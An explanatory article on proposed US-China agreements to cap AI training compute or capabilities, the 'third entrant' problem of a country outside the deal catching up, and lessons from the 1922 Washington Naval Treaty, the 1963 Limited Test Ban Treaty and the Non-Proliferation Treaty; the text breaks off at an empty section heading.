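# Agreements between rival states to limit AI compute or capabilities before a third country catches up

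## What rival states would limit, and why a third country matters

Countries competing to build the most capable AI systems could agree, by treaty or less formally, to a common limit on those systems. Most of the discussion is about the United States and China, whose companies do most of the work at the frontier. No such limit exists, and by autumn 2026 the two governments had agreed only on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Researchers have drafted treaties, designed inspections and modelled how long a deal could last, and they keep running into the problem that a limit on two countries leaves every other country free to exceed it.

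States race on AI because each fears what the other would do with a lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces this fear to the belief that the first country to build AI that matches human abilities across most tasks might soon have superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, and with it dominance over everyone else. Even a government that doesn't hold this belief may start hurrying if it suspects that its rival does.

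Such a race has three dangers, in the view of Rendall and colleagues. The rival may win it. Fear of a shifting balance of power may start a war before anyone wins. Or the winner may lose control of what it has built, and this prospect leads some analysts to think that both powers could prefer a limit, since a system that nobody controls is no use to the country that built it first. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The US president, Donald Trump, sees little to gain from restraint. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it was ahead. (At the same summit the White House said that the two leaders would call AI in general "super intelligence", so in official American statements the term no longer has the narrower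 sense above.)

### Compute and the chips that supply it

Developers train an AI model with software that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A similar unit, FLOP/s, measures speed in operations per second. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of models, estimates the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

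Dividing those numbers by the speed of a chip shows how long that much computing would take. Analysts often measure computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", each equal to one NVIDIA H100 chip. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and a long training run might get 40% of that. A single H100 would then need 10¹⁰ seconds, a little over three centuries, to do the arithmetic behind R1. A thousand of them would need about four months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000, so a thousand would cost some $31 million, excluding buildings and electricity.

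Most proposals limit compute. Better algorithms and data also improve models, but people can carry a method across a border in their heads. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue states could realistically track.

Very few firms can make such chips. NVIDIA, an American company, designs many of the leading ones, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Printing the finest circuits requires lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. In China, Huawei designs chips and SMIC manufactures them, but both are at a disadvantage because the American and Dutch governments have kept ASML's best machines out of the country since 2019. SMIC has partly worked around this. According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, SMIC surprised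 experts in 2022 by making fairly advanced chips with older machines, splitting each complex pattern into several simpler exposures.

China is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei could fit Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips for 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Huawei's chips are also slower than NVIDIA's. Its forthcoming Ascend 950DT reaches at most 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, compared with at least 35 × 10¹⁵ for NVIDIA's Rubin R200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

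The overall gap in computing power depends on the measure. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. But Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and above all rent American chips, so the American advantage in compute that companies can use is nearer 16 to 1. Counting chips without adjusting for their power gives a ratio of 3 to 1. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million chips and China 4.6 million at the end of 2025. The 16-to-1 figure matters most for an agreement, but most of the rented chips are in Southeast Asia, chiefly Malaysia and Singapore, so part of China's compute is in countries that might not sign.

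A treaty could define its limit by compute or by ability. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which states monitor, license or forbid training. Inspectors can in principle check it from chips and running time before the model is finished. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability above which states restrict developing or deploying a model. It targets what governments worry about, but nobody can test a model until it has been trained, and competent testers disagree about the same model. A compute threshold is easier to check, but it becomes outdated as algorithms improve, because the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on compute would not pause AI development even if it were below what companies commonly use.

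### The third-entrant problem

If the leader, the state with the most capable AI, stops alone, its closest rival, the follower, keeps going and draws level after some months. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, argues that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow by more than their lead over China (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

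If both rivals stop, neither can overtake the other, but the next state or company behind them, the third entrant, keeps working. Scher and colleagues expect it to catch up with both, "likely in a couple of years". This is a rough estimate, which they take from a public comparison of models and give in a single sentence. They also warn that nobody knows how long it would take to get from the 2025 frontier to superintelligence.

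Even so, if the United States could pause for six months by stopping alone and for two years by stopping together with China, as the two estimates suggest, then China's participation would add about eighteen months for a United States that wants a halt. China, as the follower, would get no pause by stopping alone, because the United States would carry on, so Chinese restraint is useful only as part of a deal. The deal would give both countries only the time before a third catches up, which they could use to make AI safer or to bring other countries in. The shorter that time is, the less reason either has to give up a lead or let in inspectors.

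ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, because so much Chinese progress comes from diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods through publication, copying, hiring or theft, that China would slow down too. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that a 16-to-1 advantage in compute should by itself put American labs about 13 months ahead. The measured gap is about half that, and the institute attributes the difference, some 6.5 months, to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Chinese labs would have less to copy if American labs held back new models. If sixteen times the compute is worth 13 months, four times the compute is worth half as much, and 80,000 Hours likewise equates distillation with a fourfold increase in Chinese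 chips.

This argument seems right for a slowdown but weaker for a halt. ChinaTalk considered limits on the labs' inputs and delays in releasing models, and in both cases the American frontier keeps moving. If the leader halts, its best public model stays on the market, and the follower can keep copying it until it catches up. After that, the follower has nothing left to copy and must rely on its own, much smaller supply of chips. So the catch-up time, the months a follower needs to reach the frontier of a leader that has halted, may well be about as short as Scher and colleagues say. It is much less clear what the follower could then do alone, with a sixteenth of the compute.

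### How far ahead the United States is

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap varying between four and fourteen months. This is the usually cited figure. It is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and it covers models up to December 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is newer and covers only cybersecurity. It reports a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which is the best of the open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run). Trump's estimate, in September 2026, was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half".

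Part of the difference between the seven-month and one-year estimates comes from how Epoch dates models. It uses their public release, but American labs often keep their best models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead. The rest may arise because the one-year estimate measures how far Chinese labs would trail without the benefits of following close behind. ChinaTalk puts that at 13 or 14 months, which is close to the president's number, though nothing in his remarks suggests that he had this calculation in mind.

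Testers also differ on how far the same model trails the frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 level with closed models from four to seven months earlier.

Months are a better unit than percentages for judging a pause, because a pause is itself a length of time and estimates in percentages swing far more. Business Today (2026) quoted Stanford University's AI Index as finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence, using the LiveBench test, put the gap at 15% early in the year, 9% in May and 3% after a DeepSeek release in September. In the later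 comparison by Tom's Hardware, on a different index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, which is 28% lower. New American models account for part of the jump, but the makers of that index had also just added tests on which Chinese models do worse. Percentages also depend heavily on how hard the questions are, since two models that both answer most of an easy test will look almost equal even if many months of work separate them.

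America's lead may be growing. Tom's Hardware suggests it could reach nine months because Washington has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and American labs have made distillation harder. For public models in late 2026, six to nine months is a fair estimate. A more exact number might not change many minds. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to slow down, nobody had a clear answer.

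### Who could come third

There is less evidence about other countries. Among those that make models, the obvious candidate is France, home of Mistral AI. Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch's index, about level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 (134.1) and well below the best American model of that spring, OpenAI's o3 (146.8). This suggests a lag of at least a little over half a year. But the margin of error on Mistral's score extends down to 125, roughly the level of GPT-4 in March 2023, so the lag could be two years. Epoch lists Google DeepMind's Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, and Gemini 3 Pro had one of the highest scores of 2025, but Google DeepMind's parent company is American and would be bound by an agreement the United States signed.

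Other countries have chips but no frontier developer. Malaysia and Singapore host most of the compute that Chinese firms rent abroad, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, runs a cluster of NVIDIA's best chips in Norway. The new American rules have left Southeast Asia with more capacity than it has customers for. Gulf states such as the United Arab Emirates have the money and energy for large data centres, but they too depend on American chips. CSIS argues that China does not need parity in total chips, only enough in one place for one lab. The same applies to a third entrant, so national totals can mislead.

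A third country would not have to start from its own best model, because it could download the strongest open-weight models. Since January 2026 these have trailed the closed frontier by four months on average, by Epoch AI's measure, so "a couple of years" looks too long as an estimate of when others could come close. Going beyond the frontier is harder. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek got near OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute, but DeepSeek had a leader to learn from. A country that wanted to pass two leaders that had halted would need many chips, and it would have to buy them through a supply chain that the United States and its allies largely control. When the United States threatened to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

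The number of third countries that could catch up also depends on how high the two leaders set their ceiling. If they set it at the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, any state with $31 million worth of H100s could reach it in four months. Epoch's speculative estimate is that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the ceiling were set there, a country would need about 125,000 H100s, costing nearly $4 billion, to reach it in four months.

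## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty that capped their fleets of capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battle cruisers. The cap lasted until the end of 1936. Finke considers the treaty relevant to AI because it put numerical limits on technology that nobody had yet developed.

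The signatories had very little to fear from countries outside the treaty. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, explained in his opening address that the naval talks included only five powers because these "control in the main the armament of the world" (Harding and Hughes, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1921). The treaty also barred the five from selling or giving warships to any foreign navy, and their shipyards could not build an outsider any warship above the treaty's limits, so an outsider that wanted a bigger battleship would have had to learn to build one (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

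### The terms

Hughes surprised the conference on its first day, 12 November 1921, with a detailed offer. All three leading navies would stop building capital ships for ten years, abandon those under construction and scrap some older ones. The Spectator (1921) counted 66 ships to be scrapped, which would leave Britain with 22, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10.

The negotiators kept most of this. The main trouble was the *Mutsu*, a powerful new Japanese battleship on Hughes's list, which Japan had hurried to finish so that it could present the conference with an accomplished fact. According to the historians in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), Japan refused to give it up, and the United States and Britain each took two extra modern battleships in compensation. These were the final figures:

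| | Capital ships kept in 1922 | Their tonnage, as each navy measured it | Eventual ceiling, tons | Ceiling for aircraft carriers, tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

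Writers usually give the ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, though the French and Italian ceilings were closer to 1.67. The ceilings applied to replacements, so each fleet would reach its share only as old ships retired. Britain kept a lead at first, and full parity with the United States was not due until 1942.

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches, though Britain kept the *Hood*, at 41,200 tons. The building holiday ran for ten years from the day of Hughes's speech, with exceptions for Britain's two new ships and for France and Italy, whose fleets were older. After the treaty came into force, a navy had six months to strip a ship marked for scrapping of its guns, ammunition, range-finders and radio, among other things, and eighteen months to sink the ship, break it up or convert it into a target.

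### Why the United States accepted parity

The United States was the richest of the five and had been building towards the world's largest battle fleet since 1916. Even the British Admiralty projected that the Americans could stay ahead in an all-out race. Hughes nevertheless offered to scrap fifteen new capital ships, which would have totalled 618,000 tons. The Spectator's *The Washington Conference* reported that some of them were 60 to 80% complete, and a press report of the time, held by the National Library of New Zealand, put the money already spent at $330 million.

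Thomas Buckley, one of the historians in Goldstein and Maurer's collection, argues that Hughes was trading away ships he was unlikely to get. Voters wanted lower taxes, and the administration doubted that Congress would pay to finish the fleet. Buckley also cites an estimate that if all three countries had completed the programmes they had begun, the ratio of American, British and Japanese capital-ship tonnage in 1928 would have been 10:11:9. The treaty set it at 10:10:6, a better ratio for the United States. To improve on that by building, the United States would have had to start another programme and hope that Britain and Japan did not respond.

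This estimate probably overstates the treaty's effect, because Japan could not afford its own programme. The navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, had admitted to a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan was "simply not up to" competing with the United States. But the general point seems right. The Americans gave up a potential lead, and they held their rivals to lower levels than they probably would have by building more ships.

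The Americans also wanted Britain to end its alliance with Japan, which it did in a separate treaty. Senate leaders put that treaty to a vote before the naval one. Britain owed American lenders a large war debt, and the prime minister, David Lloyd George, feared that a naval race would stifle the country's economic recovery.

President Warren Harding had little to lose by making the offer. A month before the conference, he told a journalist that the United States would race if the other powers refused to agree. Henry Cabot Lodge, an American delegate, did not believe that Japan or Britain would accept, and he expected them to be blamed for refusing. A rejection would also have helped the administration persuade Congress to fund its ships.

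### What Japan received

Japanese planners had insisted since 1907 on a fleet 70% as large as the American one. Sadao Asada, who worked from Japanese naval records, explains that they expected an attacker crossing the Pacific to need at least one and a half times the defender's strength. Japanese intelligence reported that the American navy used the same margin. By that standard, the American fleet would be slightly too small to win if Japan had 70% of its strength, since it would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, but large enough if Japan had 60%, since it would be 1.67 times the size.

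Kato, who led the Japanese delegation, accepted a 60% ratio in exchange for a freeze on fortifications. The United States could build no new bases or coastal defences in the Philippines, Guam or the Aleutians, and Britain could build none in Hong Kong. Japan accepted the same limits in Formosa (now Taiwan) and several island chains. Hawaii was exempt, and so was Singapore, which lay west of the area the freeze covered. Kato thought American bases near Japan mattered more than a few percentage points in the ratio, and the result supports him. John Maurer concludes that the exchange gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet.

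Hughes knew a good deal about how far Japan would compromise. Before the conference, Herbert Yardley's codebreaking bureau in New York, nicknamed the Black Chamber, had broken Japan's diplomatic cipher. According to the US Army's *Military Intelligence*, the bureau deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months and found the lowest ratio that Japan would accept. The NSA also credits Yardley's work with helping the United States out-negotiate the Japanese.

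Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, argues that popular accounts overstate the importance of the decrypts. They reached Hughes between a day and two weeks late, and his pre-conference plan hardly changed, so they mostly confirmed what he had already decided. That seems a fair reading of how he chose the ratio. The intercepts may have mattered more in giving him the confidence to refuse 70%, because he had little fear that the Japanese would go home. Even so, he had to make concessions on Pacific bases to get Japan to accept 60%.

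### Compliance without inspectors

The treaty did not provide for inspections. Each power had to tell the others which capital ships and carriers it was replacing, when it laid down and finished each new ship, and the ship's length, beam, draught and displacement. This worked well for checking the number of ships, because the treaty listed every capital ship by name and a battleship takes years to build and is very hard to hide.

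Weight was harder to measure. The negotiators had to invent "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Leaving out fuel helped navies that had to cross oceans. Naval Gazing (2018) points out that no ship was ever in this condition, so a foreign observer could only estimate the figure. The blog describes extensive cheating on tonnage and names Japan's *Mogami*-class cruisers as probably the worst case. Buckley dates most of the serious violations to the 1930s.

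The signatories also quarrelled over what the rules meant. They could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each old battleship, and British officials complained that the Americans had used this allowance to make improvements that the treaty did not permit.

Governments relied on spying to learn what the treaty did not require them to disclose. The treaty did not limit speed or require anyone to report it, but Markle recounts that American codebreakers, reading Japanese naval messages after 1930, learned that the rebuilt battleship *Nagato* could make 26 knots. The Americans gave their next two battleships a speed of 27 knots.

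### Cruisers below the line

The treaty defined a capital ship as any warship, other than a carrier, that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun wider than 8 inches. A country could build as many ships within those limits as it liked. Hughes had wanted the ratio to cover cruisers, destroyers and submarines too, but France, offended by its low share of battleships, refused. Britain would probably have blocked the idea if France had not, because it wanted more cruisers to protect its empire.

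The result was a new class of warship, the "heavy cruiser", of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Britain and Japan began large cruiser programmes soon after the conference, and the United States had built eight heavy cruisers by the end of the decade. The Japanese navy came to regard such cruisers as "semi-capital ships" and planned to use them, along with large submarines, to wear down an American fleet before the main battle. It also tried to make up for its smaller tonnage with greater skill. Its commanders ordered relentless night exercises, and in August 1927 two collisions in the dark involving four cruisers caused 120 casualties.

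The cap moved only some of the competition elsewhere. Maurer judges that the cruiser race was much cheaper and less provocative than a battleship race would have been, and the ships that the three navies had planned in 1921 support his judgment. Britain's next design, for example, was to be larger than the *Hood*.

A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on limits for cruisers. The Americans wanted to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to them, while the British said they needed 50 to 70, more than the Americans would accept or wanted to match. Congress then authorised fifteen new cruisers. At London in 1930 the three leading navies agreed to limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, with Japan getting more than the 60% under the 5:5:3 ratio for several years. All five powers extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936, according to the treaty text on NavWeaps, *International Treaty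 for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

France and Italy stayed out of the cruiser limits. The British remedy became known as the escalator clause. If building by a country outside the limits threatened one of the three countries that accepted them, the threatened country could exceed its limit, and the other two could then expand in proportion. This is the closest thing in these treaties to a rule for a third entrant. The clause kept the balance among the three but removed the fixed limit on their cruisers, and Buckley thinks it opened the way to almost unlimited building.

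### Japan's exit

Kato Tomosaburo had overruled his own navy to accept the ratio. His chief naval adviser, Kato Kanji, believed that a sovereign nation had a right to equality and considered even 70% a concession. On the day Japan accepted 60%, he was in tears and shouted that, for him, war with America had begun. Kato Tomosaburo died in August 1923. By then Kato Kanji was vice-chief of the Naval General Staff, and he spent the following years gathering officers who agreed with him. They had practical grievances too, since the navy had cut its academy's intake in 1922 to less than a fifth of the previous year's.

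In 1930 the Japanese government managed to override these officers and ratify the London treaty, but by 1934 it no longer tried to override them. On 29 December 1934 Japan's ambassador in Washington, Hiroshi Saito, gave formal notice that Japan would end the Washington treaty. In his accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, he called for an end to ratios and wrote that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed.

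Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, replied that nations should have equal security, but that this did not mean equal armaments because their needs differed. Japan's naval staff would hardly have accepted that a permanently smaller fleet gave them equal security. The two Katos had had the same argument in 1921.

Japan left the treaty at the first opportunity. The treaty was to run until 31 December 1936 and continue after that unless a member gave two years' notice, which Saito did two days before the deadline. One country's notice ended the treaty for all five. In 1936 the others tried to keep limits on the size of ships and guns while giving up the ratios, but Japan did not sign and soon began building the *Yamato* class, the "super battleships" that the treaty had delayed for fifteen years.

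### What historians dispute

Some scholars doubt that the treaty changed much. Bruce Berkowitz, quoted by Maurer, suggests that it may have been irrelevant because voters would not have paid for the battleships anyway. Maurer disagrees, pointing out that Lloyd George had sought a naval agreement twice in 1919 and failed, and that by early 1921 his government had reluctantly decided to build. Most of the participants expected a deal that let the Americans finish their programme and the others build some new ships. Maurer has the better case, at least for Britain, whose cabinet wanted to save money but was unwilling to fall behind.

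The treaty's savings are uncertain. American naval spending stayed near $350 million a year through the 1920s, and the historian William Braisted suggests the money went into carriers and aircraft instead.

The historians in the collection also explain the treaty's end differently. Asada stresses the navy's resentment of the ratio. Maurer puts more weight on Japan's conflict with China and on the Depression, which radicalised Japanese politics. Buckley blames the Americans as well, for treating the 5:5:3 ratio as almost sacred while neglecting the political agreements over China and the Pacific that accompanied it in 1922. The navy resented the ratio from the start, so resentment alone can't explain why Japan stayed for twelve years and then left. Japan left only once its government would no longer hold the navy back. Buckley and Maurer agree that a limit on weapons will not last without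 a political settlement to support it.

Historians agree less on whether the treaty left Britain and the United States weaker when war came. Corelli Barnett called the conference one of the great catastrophes of English history and thought Britain should have kept its alliance with Japan. Maurer thinks the mistake came in the 1930s, when both countries kept trying to save the treaty instead of taking its collapse as a signal to rearm.

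## The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Unlike the naval powers of 1922, which had almost no outsiders to worry about, the United States and the Soviet Union of the early 1960s had to worry about other countries getting nuclear weapons. By 1961 the two rivals, Britain and France had all tested nuclear weapons, and China was working on a bomb. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have one in the 1970s. He tried and failed to get the Soviet Union to act with him against China. In 1968 the two rivals agreed on a general rule against new nuclear powers, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most of the world has kept to it.

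### Kennedy's approach to Khrushchev

In January 1963 Kennedy told his National Security Council that the main purpose of a treaty banning nuclear tests was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. He had some reason to think that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted the same. The Soviets had helped China's nuclear programme in the 1950s, but the 1958 crisis over Taiwan unnerved them, according to Shen and Xia, who worked from Chinese and Russian archives. In June 1959 Khrushchev broke a promise to supply a sample bomb, and by August 1960 he had recalled all the Soviet specialists working on Chinese weapons.

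According to the National Security Archive (2001), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear facilities or sending in paramilitaries. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed options ranging from propaganda to a single tactical nuclear weapon, but in their covering memo they called open force unrealistic. China might sign a test ban under duress and then break it, and an American attack could start a wider war. The Chiefs thought China might give in quickly if the Soviets approved of the attack, but they doubted that the Soviets would.

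The civilians were more hopeful. On 21 June William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, told a White House meeting that the United States and the Soviet Union could deal with China's programme together, if need be by "an accidental drop". The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) points out that such an accident would have been hard to stage deep inside China.

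Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, went to Moscow in July to negotiate the test ban, with instructions to sound out Khrushchev on joint action against the Chinese programme. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that Khrushchev did not respond to hints that a Chinese bomb ought to worry him, and argued that China would be "more restrained" once it had one. He also would not discuss a general agreement against spreading nuclear weapons. Harriman reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that the Soviets had "brushed subject off" several times, though he had used it to "hammer away at China".

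Khrushchev's stated reason for refusing was that a Chinese test would change little. He said that exploding a bomb was different from producing weapons, according to a State Department intelligence paper of September 1963 that the National Security Archive has published. He may have meant it, but he also had other reasons. His government was still trying to mend its quarrel with China, and a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow at the same time, attacking Soviet policy. The Soviets also had little left to threaten China with, since they had already withdrawn their specialists. A senior CIA official had judged in 1962 that they were unlikely to gain enough leverage to change China's mind.

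The Soviets were also more worried about West Germany than about China. The United States was proposing a "multilateral force", a NATO fleet with nuclear weapons in which European allies would take part. American officials saw it as a way to keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb, but the Soviets saw it as a step towards a West German bomb. When Kennedy's national security adviser raised China with the Soviet ambassador in May, the ambassador complained about the multilateral force. Harriman stopped pressing for an agreement on the spread of nuclear weapons partly because he expected the same reply.

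The test ban also gave Khrushchev a less risky way to act against China. Later in the talks, Harriman cabled that the Soviets wanted to isolate China but have the pressure appear to come from other countries, especially poor ones. The Soviets even insisted on a withdrawal clause that would not look aimed at China. So Khrushchev was willing to embarrass China but did not want to be seen joining the Americans in coercing it.

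### What the test ban stopped

The negotiators had hoped to ban all nuclear tests. In 1958 scientists from both sides agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions of at least one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions of at least five. But instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. They asked for 20 visits a year, then 8 to 10, and Kennedy would have considered five. Khrushchev offered two or three. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he withdrew the offer when he met Harriman on 15 July 1963. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

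The United States and the Soviet Union banned only the nuclear tests they could monitor from outside each other's territory. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which they and Britain signed on 5 August 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), an American study of three historical cases, likewise found that rival great powers cooperate more readily on nuclear matters when cheating is hard to conceal.

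The test ban treaty ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests, which considerably reduced radioactive fallout. It did much less to slow the arms race. Burr and Montford argue that it helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. France and China refused to sign and went on to test in the atmosphere for years. Some of Kennedy's advisers understood at the time that a country without the bomb could still develop one by testing underground, at greater expense, but they thought the treaty "was worth a try".

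China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964 at Lop Nur, in the Xinjiang desert, as the Wilson Quarterly's *China Builds Bomb* recounts. The test came fourteen months after the treaty and a little over four years after the Soviet specialists had left. In July 1963 American analysts had guessed that it would happen in 1964 or 1965, but they were right largely by luck. They had assumed that China would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, but no such reactor existed. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which American officials had seen in photographs and thought too small to produce it.

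The United States did not attack China. A State Department study had concluded that Chinese bombs, or even long-range missiles, would not remove the "basic asymmetry" between the two countries, and that American policy did not need to change. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) reports that senior officials received the study well. They could tolerate a new nuclear power because a few bombs did not threaten the lead of a country with thousands. A government that expected superintelligence to make its first owner dominant would find a third entrant much harder to tolerate.

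### The bargain of 1968

In August 1962 the US Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, suggested to the Soviet ambassador that their countries need not agree on whose bomb would be most dangerous, because both would be better off if no further country built one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970, rests on the same reasoning. By then Washington had dropped the multilateral force. A general rule let the Soviets restrain West Germany, and let the Americans restrain many other countries, without either having to name its targets.

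The Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes two bargains, one between the superpowers and one between them and the rest of the world. The second started from the Non-Proliferation Treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. China, the country Kennedy had most wanted to stop, had exploded its first device a little over two years before the cutoff.

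Every other member promised not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV recognised their right to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and committed members to share equipment and knowledge. Article VI obliged all parties to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and towards disarmament. The history *The Nuclear Club* treats the Article VI promise as what the five gave in exchange for legal recognition of their arsenals. The five have done little to fulfil it. Article VI sets no deadline, and New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

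Article III requires the members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. The five nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept them. Under safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare its accounts with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to watch for changes between visits. These checks are meant to detect missing material before the state can turn it into a bomb. Finke calls this degree of voluntary control by an international body unprecedented at the time, and attributes it to how strongly governments believed in the danger of nuclear war.

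*Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019) argues that the superpowers cooperated on the IAEA partly out of self-interest, after their competition to share nuclear technology with client states began to endanger their own dominance.

A member can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The treaty was to last 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend it. States that wanted faster disarmament could have made their support for renewal conditional on it. In 1995, however, American diplomats won an indefinite and unconditional extension, outmanoeuvring most of the world's states, according to *A Subtle Call to Greatness*. The members without the bomb gave up most of their leverage over the five that had it.

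### Who stayed out and what kept the others in

India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. India complained that the treaty gave a permanent privilege to the countries that had built them first. France and China did not join until 1992, although the treaty had recognised their arsenals from the beginning. South Africa built six bombs in secret, dismantled them and joined in 1991. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea has kept its weapons.

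Even so, fewer states have the bomb than Kennedy feared. More than thirty have explored building one, and nine have one. BASIC's *How Do We Change the Global Nuclear Order?* argues that states held back by choice, because a world full of nuclear states was in nobody's interest, and that the treaty only put this into words. That may be true of most members, but it doesn't explain the restraint of states with nuclear-armed enemies nearby, such as West Germany and South Korea, which also had American troops and promises of protection.

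The historian Francis Gavin regards such guarantees, along with treaties and coercion, as part of a consistent American strategy of "inhibition". In *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017), Hal Brands asks how much of the effect came from the promises and how much from the troops. Either way, the United States has to maintain the effect. South Koreans have been losing confidence in the American guarantee, according to an essay by Do Young Lee discussed in *Navigating the New Nuclear Map*.

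American pressure on friendly states had mixed results. In July 1963 Kennedy warned Israel's new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, that American support would be "seriously jeopardized" without regular inspections of Israel's reactor (The Times of Israel, *Kennedy warned Eshkol US support was ‘jeopardized’ without nuclear inspections*). Israel still built nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller and Or Rabinowitz, whose work is reviewed in Maddux's forum, show that the United States then settled for pressing Israel, South Africa and Pakistan to keep their weapons hidden and untested, so that other countries would feel less need to build their own.

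The United States did not always press hard. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, suspects that all three countries would have faced heavier penalties if the United States had needed them less.

### Whether the superpowers colluded

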